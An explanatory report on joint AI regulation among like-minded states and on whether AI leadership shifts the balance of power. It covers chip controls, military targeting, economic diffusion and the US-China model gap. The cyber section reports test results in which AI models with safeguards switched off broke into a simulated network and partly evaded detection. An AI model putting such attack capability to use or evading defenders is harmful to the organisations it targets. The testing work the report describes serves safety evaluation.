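# Joint AI Regulation by Like-Minded States amid Geopolitical Competition

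## What does it mean for states to regulate AI jointly?

Joint regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means that several states adopt common rules on how companies and public bodies build, test, sell and use AI systems. Most AI law is national, but a company may train a model in one country on chips from a second and sell access to it in a hundred more, so a government acting alone can regulate only part of what it wants to. States have therefore tried to act together since the late 2010s, mostly through declarations and standards and, in Europe, through binding law. Meanwhile, the United States and China are competing to lead the technology, and a government that adopts one side's rules or equipment may damage its relations with the other.

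### The competitors and their aims

The United States wants its companies to stay ahead and the rest of the world to run on American chips, data centres and models. *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) sets out the White House's offer to partner countries. They would own the infrastructure that American firms built for them, and US agencies would help with finance and technical volunteers. China wants AI used across its whole economy, which is the aim of its "AI Plus" policy (translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how Chinese leaders have alternated between growth and control since 2017, depending on how strong they thought the country's technology and economy were. China also wants a larger part in writing international rules, partly through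 the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it launched in Shanghai in July 2026.

The European Union passed its AI Act so that it could use AI without giving up its protections for consumers and fundamental rights, and it also wants AI companies of its own. Other states have something that the leaders need. The United States Institute of Peace estimated in February 2025 that Taiwan made over 90% of the world's most sophisticated chips. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print them. The Gulf monarchies have capital and energy, and India has engineers and a vast number of users. All of them want access to the best systems, and most want a say in the terms of that access.

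### Models, compute and chips

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing power used to train and run such models. Because it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres, governments can count it and stop it at a border more easily than any other input to AI. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Its developer cannot recall it, and a regulator who wants it changed has no single company to approach. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which helps developers who are behind catch up at lower cost.

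Chip export controls are government limits on selling advanced AI chips, or the machines that make them, to named countries or firms. They can restrict sales without banning them. In the six months before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the United States kept its tight controls on the best chips but eased those on others, including Nvidia's H200, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that Nvidia may sell China no more than half as many H200s as it sells at home, that an American laboratory must verify each shipment, and that buyers must certify that they will not use the chips for military purposes. The deal also routes 25% of the revenue through the United States.

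### A scale of joint regulation

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) uses political scientist John Ruggie's definition of multilateralism as the coordination of relations among three or more states under general principles that specify appropriate conduct for a class of actions. Here the actions are building and using AI. States can coordinate more or less deeply, and the scale below runs from the arrangement that restricts a government's freedom least to the one that restricts it most.

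1. States sign shared principles, and each decides alone what follows from them. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, one of many such texts in Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).
2. States back common technical standards, which fix how to do or measure something. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, is voluntary, though a law or a contract can make it compulsory.
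3. States recognise each other's tests. Each keeps its own rules but accepts the other's results, as the European Union and the United States do with inspections of many medicine factories. A developer whose model passed an evaluation in Japan would not have to repeat it in Britain.
4. States adopt identical binding rules. The AI Act applies in all 27 countries of the European Union.
5. States hand powers to a common authority that can inspect, license or punish. Three founders of OpenAI proposed one in 2023, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, for systems that might exceed human abilities.

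Most of what governments have agreed on AI falls near the top of this list and is soft law, meaning commitments that no court enforces. States can also use several of these forms of cooperation at once. The Carnegie Endowment expected a patchwork of bodies, some open to every state and some only to like-minded ones, rather than a single world regulator. Political difficulty does not rise evenly down the list. Mutual recognition leaves national law alone, but it requires close technical agreement, because an official in London can rely on a test from Tokyo only if both countries test for the same danger.

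Joint regulation applies to the companies and agencies of the member states and relies on those states' own regulators and courts. Arms control, by contrast, is a bargain between rivals about the weapons each may build or deploy against the other. It depends heavily on inspection because neither side trusts the other.

Rivals can also make more modest agreements than arms control. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent accidental nuclear detonations while both kept building warheads. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Two months later, the US Treasury secretary said that Presidents Trump and Xi wanted humans to take part in every military decision that uses AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions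 should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Such understandings may make an accident between the two powers less likely, but they put no new duty on any AI company.

In a supply-chain alliance, by contrast, members agree on whom to buy from and sell to. The main example is Pax Silica, the US-led grouping on AI supply chains. A country can be a reliable partner in chips and minerals without requiring anyone to test an AI model. At the group's June 2026 summit, the American official Jacob Helberg argued against approaching AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

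### Two meanings of development

AI development means building and deploying AI systems, while economic development means raising living standards in poorer countries. Either can happen without the other. A new data centre in Virginia advances AI development but may do nothing for a clinic in Malawi, and a cheap, two-year-old model could help that clinic's patients without advancing the technology.

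Speakers shift from one sense to the other, often to their own advantage. Kratsios argued in New Delhi that a focus on safety and speculative risks shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He may be right, but his claim is about economic development, so evidence about how fast American laboratories progress cannot settle it.

The difference matters in negotiations. The United Nations gathered more than 1,500 written submissions before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Capacity-building covers the skills, infrastructure and institutions that let a country use AI and have some influence over it. A minister from a poorer country who asks for rules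 that "serve development" probably means this rather than a faster race to build the most advanced AI.

### Safety, security and *anquan*

Chinese policy texts regularly pair development with *anquan*, a word that covers both safety and security. Zhao (2026), a computer scientist at Wuhan University, offers a quick way to tell the two apart in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*. Safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm the surroundings may do to the system. A self-driving car that fails to notice a pedestrian has a safety problem, while one that a stranger can steer over the internet has a security problem, which may soon become a safety problem too. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, English readers saw a change of priorities, but the customary Chinese translation uses *anquan*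 in both names.

Translators into English therefore have to choose between "safety" and "security" for *anquan*, and their choice varies even within a document. The *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, published by the Chinese standards committee TC260, has "safety" in its English title but "equal emphasis on development and security" among its first principles. In the bilingual edition of China's national security white paper from Foreign Languages Press (2025), a single sentence translates *anquan* both ways, in "safety of the people" and "political security". Political security in Chinese usage means above all the rule of the Communist Party. China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes puts development first in its Chinese name and safety first in its English name, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025).

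Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure how differently European, American and Chinese policy texts from 2023–2025 use "safety" and its Chinese counterpart, *anquan*. They scored pairs of words by how much more often the two appear in the same 15-word window than chance would predict. A score of 0 means chance, and 1 means that the words never appear apart. The word most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in the European texts (0.52) and "robustness" in the American ones (0.38). For *anquan*, it was "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under one name, and that technical adjustment alone cannot align them.

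Their counts do not support conclusions that strong. "Health" appears in 975 windows of the European texts, which is solid evidence. "Robustness" appears in 15 windows of the American texts, the number that a single occurrence would produce as a 15-word window slides past it. "Stability" appears in 135 windows, so it may occur as few as nine times. The counts therefore give some support to the contrast between Brussels and Beijing, but almost none to the description of Washington. The American texts also include an executive order by President Biden that his successor revoked in January 2025.

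Regulators' demands on companies are better evidence of a state's aims than the wording of public pledges. In December 2024 Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge whose English version promised "AI safety and security". Some Western researchers took it as a sign that Chinese and Western views on catastrophic risks were converging. China Media Project (2025), which studies Chinese media and political language, compared the pledge with standards that China's internet regulator released three months later and that ten of the 17 signatories had helped to prepare. The standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it monthly and cover 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". A body involved in the drafting also helped to write sample questions, which treat the democratisation of Taiwan as a threat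 to national unity. CSET also reads the standards as concerned with content that the Party finds objectionable, though it is unsure how closely companies will follow them.

Chinese officials may still care about catastrophic risk, since a government can worry about engineered viruses and dissent at the same time. But two governments could both promise to "test frontier models for safety" and keep that promise even if one checked whether models help with bioweapons and the other checked what they say about Taiwan. Unless a joint text names the harm it is meant to prevent, it commits its signatories to little.

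Some differences of wording are harmless. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements from September 2026, in which the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China and Beijing announced an "AI Dialogue". Nobody was misled, because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The two governments had also endorsed "strategic stability" in May, but the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) warned that they define that term differently.

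### Who counts as like-minded

Like-minded states are states that cooperate because they share interests or political values. But a state often shares interests with some countries and values with others.

India is a democracy and works with the United States, Japan and Australia in the Quad, but it also belongs to BRICS, alongside China and Russia. At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, it took what USIP called a middle ground between American deregulation and European caution. Despite their shared values, the United States did not give India the best terms. Kratsios reminded his Indian hosts that the Biden administration's rule on AI exports had put their country in a "second tier".

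Turkey has been in NATO since 1952, so it would qualify for a coalition based on existing alliances. It also bought Russian air-defence missiles, and Washington removed it from the F-35 fighter programme in 2019 as a result. Its treatment of journalists and courts would probably keep it out of any coalition that required its members to be democracies. The United Arab Emirates would fail that requirement outright, since voters there do not choose the government. But it has the money and energy for very large data centres and needs American chips to fill them. A coalition built around compute would want to include it, and Washington has more leverage over its conduct than over that of many democracies.

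The United States presents the opposite difficulty. It shares values and alliances with most of the likely members but rejects the joint regulation they would be pursuing. "We totally reject global governance of AI", Kratsios said in February 2026. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that Trump repeated the point at the United Nations in September, and Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that he did so again before Asian and Pacific leaders in November. China, by contrast, does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, as The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) noted. Many European governments are closer to Beijing than to Washington on whether common rules should exist, though plainly not on what those rules should protect.

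The United States does not object to every step on the scale. In the same New Delhi speech, Kratsios announced an initiative on technical standards for AI agents. In September 2026, ministers from the G20, which includes China, India and the European Union, issued a consensus statement supporting pro-innovation policy and workforce training. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presented the statement as an American success. Almost every government is like-minded enough to agree to such a statement, but a binding rule needs states that agree on the harm, trust each other's inspectors and want the rule. Under its present policy, the United States is not one of those states.

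## Can leadership in AI shift the balance of power?

Washington's refusal to accept common rules makes sense if a lead in AI brings power over other states, since signing such rules might give some of that power away. A lead could bring a country power in five main ways: the country could fight better, break into its rivals' networks, grow richer, control something that other countries need, or use AI to improve AI faster than anyone else can. The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks and weakest for self-improving AI, on which the boldest predictions depend.

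### Military advantage

Modern armies collect far more images and signals than their analysts can review. AI can label possible targets in satellite and drone pictures, combine them with other intelligence and suggest which aircraft or missile to use. An officer then approves or rejects the strike. A force that does this in minutes needs fewer staff and may hit a missile launcher before it moves.

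The best-documented system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. In army exercises in 2023–24, about 20 people using Maven matched the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that Maven picked out the top-priority targets and helped to choose the weapons.

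Speed also protected American crews. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a US Air Force officer, quotes the head of the service's special operations command, who credited AI with cutting the time it takes to get a threat warning to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

It is hard to say how much of the bombing campaign's pace came from AI. An attacker who chooses the day a war starts can prepare targets for months, so the first-day total reflects preparation as well as software. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026), and neither the Pentagon nor Palantir would comment on how Maven had performed. The comparison with 2003 is between an exercise and a real war.

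More importantly, hitting more targets may not win wars. The United States struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said his forces had met their military objectives by then. Yet *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in late November. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, and finding targets faster adds little once they run out. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

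Speed also did harm on the first day, when a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published its findings.

The war is therefore good evidence that AI can make a strong military faster, but weak evidence that AI changes who wins. The war is also a poor guide to one between the United States and China, because Iran was already much weaker than its opponent before anyone used Maven, and China would have its own AI systems.

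### Cyber capability

Skilled hackers are scarce and take years to train. If an AI model can find software flaws and use them to move through a network, a government can run as many copies as its compute allows. The government could then read a rival's plans, steal its designs or prepare to cut its electricity and transport in a crisis.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes attacks by AI models on a cyber range, a simulated company network that testers can break into without harming anyone. AISI spent five months building the range, called Zero Energy, with a security firm, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy had none, so the models had to discover a route that nobody had planned. The results below, for three OpenAI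 models, come from AISI and from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Runs that broke the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so a member of the public could not expect the same help. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The most important limitation is that the network had no live defenders. The security company Irregular had tested GPT-6 Astra in September, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success of 100% in simulated network attacks but only 52% in evading detection. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 51% in evasion. Irregular also did not see GPT-6 Astra succeed against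 fully hardened targets. A real security team might therefore have stopped an attack that succeeded on Zero Energy.

OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if, among other things, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI said its results support that rating for both Astra models. A simulated company is still quite different from a foreign power grid or a military command network, which have old equipment, isolated systems and guards.

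The zero in the first row matters most for the balance of power. A country whose best model matched GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed every attempt at a task that the leader always completed. Progress was also quick, since in April the best model had only just managed to take over a small, weakly defended network. A lead of some months can therefore give a country a large advantage in cyber operations, but once a rival has an equally good model, the leader keeps only what it has already stolen or repaired.

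A leader in AI can also give its allies early access to new models. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, so British officials learned what it could do in time to warn companies at home. Such access gives allies a reason to maintain close ties with the leader.

### Economic growth

The economic route is slower but affects more of a country's power. If AI raises what each worker produces, the economy grows, and the government can collect more tax without raising rates and spend it on weapons, research or foreign aid. A larger economy is also a larger market, and other governments will make concessions to keep their companies in it.

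Suppose two economies start at the same size. The leader uses AI to grow at 10% a year, far faster than rich countries normally grow, and the follower grows at 3%. After *n* years the leader is (1.10 ÷ 1.03)ⁿ times as large as the follower, which is 1.93 times after ten years. If the follower learns to use the same technology after two years and then also grows at 10%, the ratio stops rising at 1.14. If learning to use it takes five years, the ratio stops rising at 1.39.

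The growth rates are the same in every version, so only the length of the lead determines whether the leader ends up nearly twice as large or 14% larger. Anyone who claims that AI will transform the balance of power through growth must therefore explain why the follower cannot copy the leader. The example also assumes that the country with the best AI grows faster, which may be wrong.

### Invention or diffusion?

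In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that economic leadership goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, whoever invented it. A general-purpose technology is one that keeps improving, has many different uses and becomes more valuable as other technologies change around it. Electricity is the usual example. Factory owners gained little from swapping a steam engine for an electric motor, but they gained a lot when they later rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor.

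Scholars who disagree with Ding argue that a country rises by dominating the fastest-growing new industries, or "leading sectors". Ding tests both explanations against the history of three industrial revolutions. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss his cases in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, and Ding replies.

- **Britain in the First Industrial Revolution.** Many British industries adopted machinery, while mechanics' institutes offered night lectures to people who would build and repair it. Ding thinks this mattered more than dominating any one new industry.
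- **The United States and Germany in the Second.** Germany led in chemistry, with the best scientists and the famous breakthroughs. The United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories and pulled ahead in productivity.
- **Japan and the United States in the Third.** Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake them. But American firms, including those in services, made wider use of computers, and their productivity rose in the 1990s.

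The common factor, in Ding's view, is what he calls skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, courses and professions that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers. In the chemical industry, for example, German production relied on highly trained chemists working in batches, according to Fang and Zhang (2025) in *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership*, and few other countries could copy it. The Americans turned the same knowledge into chemical engineering, which a university could teach to thousands. Ding judges that the United States is better placed than China to do this for AI, so his theory does not favour the country that is behind in invention.

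Daniel Drezner, one of the reviewers, objects that the theory works only in hindsight, because a government cannot act on the advice if nobody can tell in advance which technology will prove general-purpose. He adds that the benefits arrive decades later, when the politicians responsible for them have left office. David Kang argues more simply that Japan had too few people to overtake the United States. He overstates the population gap by giving the United States 350 million people in the 1990s, when it had about 250 million at the start of the decade. Ding answers that Japan's challenge was still real, since its economy reached 71% of the size of the American one. He puts China's at about 65% today.

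China's rise since 1990 fits Ding's argument better than Kang's review acknowledges. Kang puts Chinese growth at an average of 9.5% a year from 1990 to 2019, close to the leader's rate in the example above. This growth shifted the balance of power considerably, and much of the technology behind it came from abroad.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might drive its own diffusion, which is the hardest question for Ding. Earlier technologies spread slowly because people had to learn how to use them. If an AI agent can redesign a company's software or train its staff, the kind of engineer shortage that held back electricity may matter less, and past lags of several decades would be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread. But an agent cannot by itself change a hospital's legal liability or persuade a ministry to reorganise. Software will probably change quickly and heavily regulated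 work slowly, which would leave Ding's conclusion intact for much of the economy.

If he is right, a government that delays its best laboratories by a few months gives up little national power. It would lose more by making it hard for factories, schools and clinics to use the models that already exist.

### How militaries adopt technology

Armed forces also have to absorb a new technology before it makes them stronger. Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the standard account, argues that who adopts an innovation depends on how much money it takes and how far an organisation must change to use it. Expensive innovations favour rich states. Those that require new habits and careers can hurt established powers, whose officers rose by mastering the old way of fighting. For example, the British navy pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the American and Japanese navies did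 more to build a way of fighting around it.

In a 2018 article, Horowitz applied this to AI, which he compared to the combustion engine or electricity rather than to a weapon. He argued that if civilian companies drive progress and armies use much the same software, military AI will spread fast and the first country to have it will not stay ahead for long. A leader would keep its advantage longer if military AI needed secret research or computing power that few states could afford. The evidence since 2018 is mixed. Private companies do lead, which should help military AI spread, but their best models need enormous amounts of compute, which could slow it.

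Ding and Dafoe (2021) conclude in *Engines of Power* that general-purpose technologies change armies slowly and in many small ways, and that they favour countries with a strong civilian industry to draw on. They dispute the idea that technologies from the private sector quickly even out military strength. Their evidence comes from how armed forces adopted electricity between the 1870s and the Second World War. In 1904, Russia's military became the first to jam enemy radio in battle, but it could not take full advantage of this early success. Russia had few electrical firms or engineers, and its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

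Horowitz and Ding can both be right if a technology spreads more easily than the ability to use it. A poor country's military may be able to download an open-weight model, but connecting it to radar, satellites and trained crews is harder. CSIS reports that Maven drew on 179 sources of data in 2024 for American operations in the Middle East alone.

Maven's history supports those who expect institutions to slow adoption. The Pentagon began the project in 2017, nine years before the war with Iran. Google left in 2018 after its employees protested, and control of the programme moved between offices several times. In April 2025 government auditors found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide its larger plan to link sensors and commanders across the armed forces. But adoption can speed up once the early obstacles are gone. Palantir claims that the number of Maven users doubled every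 six months for more than two years, which would mean growth from 20,000 in May 2025 to about 80,000 a year later. Slow institutions delay the advantage a country gains from AI, which does the most harm when its lead is short.

### Control of what others depend on

A country can gain power over others by selling them AI technology they depend on, even if it does not use AI itself. Once a foreign government has built its tax office, banks and army on American chips and models, switching is slow and expensive. The supplier can then ask for concessions in return for continued access, or threaten to withdraw it. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that, as of May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power and China 15%. Military ties can create the same dependence. NATO allies already use Maven, an American military AI system, and the American command for the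 Middle East has announced a joint AI task force with the United Arab Emirates.

The strength of such a threat depends on the product. A supplier can take only minutes to shut off a model that runs in its own data centres, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that someone has downloaded. Chips fall in between, because a country can keep using the ones it owns but may be unable to buy the next generation. Threats also become less effective with use. A government that has lost access once, or watched a neighbour lose it, will pay more for a worse product that nobody can take away. This is one reason India, Japan, the European Union and the Gulf states want their own part of the supply chain.

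Fang and Zhang distinguish being ahead in a technology from leading other countries. By their definition, a state leads only if others accept its rules and standards, and buying its products does not count. They contrast Jamaica's Usain Bolt, who was faster than his competitors but did not lead them, with Britain's Sebastian Coe, who went on to head world athletics and change its rules. Their main example from technology is Huawei. China had the better product in Huawei's cheap 5G equipment, but many other countries followed the United States in banning it because the US government was better connected.

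If power over AI comes partly from writing rules that others adopt, a country that refuses to write any common rules gives up some of that power, however good its models are. But the countries that followed Washington in banning Huawei had their own security worries, and many relied on American protection, so it is hard to know how much leadership in technology influenced their choice.

### AI that speeds up AI research

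All of these advantages fade if rivals catch up, but the strongest claim about AI is that they may not be able to. A better model helps its developer write software, run experiments and design the next model, which then helps even more. If each round is faster than the one before, a small lead grows by itself.

The idea is appealing because AI could widen the leader's advantage by speeding up research. Suppose a follower is six months behind and AI makes research ten times as fast. Six months of research now produces what used to take five years. The follower is still six months behind, but the gap between its systems and the leader's is much larger.

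AI has begun to help with AI research. CSIS notes that many technology companies say AI agents, supervised by human engineers, now do most of their software development. But research also involves large experiments, which need chips and electricity, and smarter AI cannot quickly produce more of either. A chip shortage slows every country, but it slows those with few chips the most. Segal warns that if advanced AI keeps needing huge amounts of capital and compute, and also learns to improve itself, middle powers will never catch up. Both conditions are still uncertain. Many leaders of the top laboratories think superintelligence, meaning AI better than people in every field, could arrive within three to five years, but other researchers doubt it.

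In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead in technology and other resources a decisive strategic advantage if it is large enough for one actor to dominate the world completely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that democracies combine to maintain a more limited advantage. Both ideas depend on whether the leader can use its advantage before others respond. Inventing a better missile in a week does not help much if the factory takes three years to build. Software can take effect immediately, so a leader in a hurry would probably depend on cyberattacks, and the Zero Energy results make that scenario more believable than it was a year ago.

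Ding's history suggests otherwise, since none of the winning countries gained much in the first years after an invention. But all his cases are technologies that relied on people to improve them. They will not be a reliable guide if AI research speeds itself up, though without that speedup a decisive advantage from AI is very unlikely.

### Nuclear weapons and sabotage

Nuclear weapons would limit what even a very large lead in AI could achieve. Political scientist James Fearon makes this case in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection on artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning roughly AI that can do most valuable tasks as well as people can. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker must destroy or disable nearly all its weapons at once. The attacker cannot rehearse under real conditions, and the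 defender can use decoys, move its launchers at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Fearon concludes that AGI will provide neither a reliable first strike nor a perfect defence. However rich the leading state becomes, it still cannot safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

Nuclear deterrence is a strong argument against the idea that leadership in AI could lead to world domination, but a weaker one against the idea that it could cause large shifts in power. Nuclear weapons do not stop a rival from taking markets, stealing secrets or winning over allies. They also protect only the states that have them and any allies those states would fight for, and most countries that have to choose between American and Chinese technology have no nuclear weapons.

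Karl Mueller, another contributor, argues that leaders act on what they expect a technology to do. If a rival government believes that its nuclear forces will soon be useless, it may attack while they still work, even if Fearon is right that they are safe.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let another reach dominance through AI. They expect that a rival would first spy on the leading project, then use cyberattacks to ruin the training of its models, and bomb its data centres if necessary. Because every government knows this, they argue, none can expect a bid for dominance to succeed. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already exists.

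Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI development is less like nuclear deterrence than the name suggests. A nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas a saboteur has to act before the dangerous event, based on guesses about what is happening inside a foreign company. It must recognise the right moment and do lasting damage without starting the war it hoped to prevent. Algorithms can also survive damage to a data centre, since they can be carried away on a hard drive. The country with the best AI for cyberattacks will usually also be the best at protecting its own computers, so a rival's surest option would be bombing, and few governments would bomb a nuclear power to stop a training run.

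Sabotage could still slow a leader down without deterring it. Mueller suggests that a leading state could protect its facilities, threaten to retaliate or reassure its rivals, for instance by being open about its work or sharing technology. Retaliation is difficult when nobody can prove who was behind a cyberattack. Reassurance works only if outsiders can check the state's claims, so even a government that cares mainly about power has a reason to accept some inspection.

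The contributors disagree about whether a faster race would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone else is to AGI, so a quick and open race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues that companies under pressure already cut corners on safety and will do more damage as their systems improve. Kreps's argument depends on the race being both fast and open, but governments that expect AI to bring power have good reason to hide their progress.

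### Who holds the capability?

American AI belongs to companies, though much of this debate treats the US and Chinese governments as the owners of their countries' AI. Segal compares more than $109 billion of private investment in AI in 2024 with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the following fiscal year. Adding defence spending would still leave private investment far larger. These companies know more about their models than any regulator does, and they could cut off a small country in a dispute over tax or online content without asking Washington.

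In the months before the war with Iran, the Pentagon discovered that it could not easily replace Anthropic's model Claude, which supplied Maven's language abilities. Anthropic refused to allow the military "any lawful use" of Claude because it wanted to keep its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then named Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, CSIS reports. But Claude was the only model of its kind in the system, and connecting another to classified networks takes a lot of work.

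Governments can respond by finding other suppliers. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide AI on classified networks, so no company will be as hard to replace as Anthropic was. A state can also license companies, buy from them or take them to court, and in wartime it can compel them. Segal thinks China has an advantage here because the Communist Party sets the direction and companies follow, even when their interests differ. If Washington punishes a company for setting limits, foreign buyers may trust American technology less and depend on it less, which would reduce American power abroad.

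## How large is the American lead, and does it last?

The United States has far more computing power than China, and its best models are several months ahead. China has more electricity and installs more factory robots. Which lead matters depends on what a government wants from AI, since a cyberattack needs the best model available, while economic growth needs a good model in wide use.

The gap between models is the hardest to measure. On 9 October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%, the lowest on record. Less than three weeks later, scores on another index implied a gap of more than 20%. Most of the difference came from the choice of tests.

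### Months between models

Evaluators measure the gap as the number of months since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index of capability. On that index, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a similar method. It assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI (2026) fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and concluded in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind.

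DeepSeek admitted to lagging by only three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. On a public science test, its model scored 90% against 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, it scored 44% against 78%. CAISI's figure is probably the better one, even though CAISI belongs to one of the competing governments, because developers can train for a public test and CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results.

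Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released on 16 July, seemed to close the gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the newest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building web pages. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) calculated that K3 trailed the leading US models by 1.2 to 1.6 months on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives heavy weight to coding and agent tasks, and by 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary version of Epoch AI's score.

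Both figures are backward-looking. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, and it is longer than the backward-looking gap if the leader has been speeding up. Based on the trend up to July, scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview by March 2027, 11 months after its launch in April 2026.

The scores below come from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Yang's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), iFeng's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), and Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026).

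| Date in 2026 | Measure | Best American | Best Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Average steps completed in a 32-step simulated cyberattack | 28.5 | 17 |
| Late October | Artificial Analysis index, version 5 | 58 | 46 |
| 16–22 November | Arena, a rating based on users' blind votes | 1527 | 1488 |
| 8 December | Artificial Analysis index, version 5 | 65 | 47 |

The Arena result looks nearly even. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. But Claude Fable 5.2, which led the Artificial Analysis index by December, ranked only seventh on Arena. Arena voters choose the answer they like better, and many ordinary requests are too easy to separate the best models.

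Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index gives 60% of its weight to tests whose questions or answers are private, and more than half to complex agent tasks. On its autonomous research test, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%. Yang reports that the move to version 5 widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. That increase therefore reflects the new tests rather than a sudden American advance.

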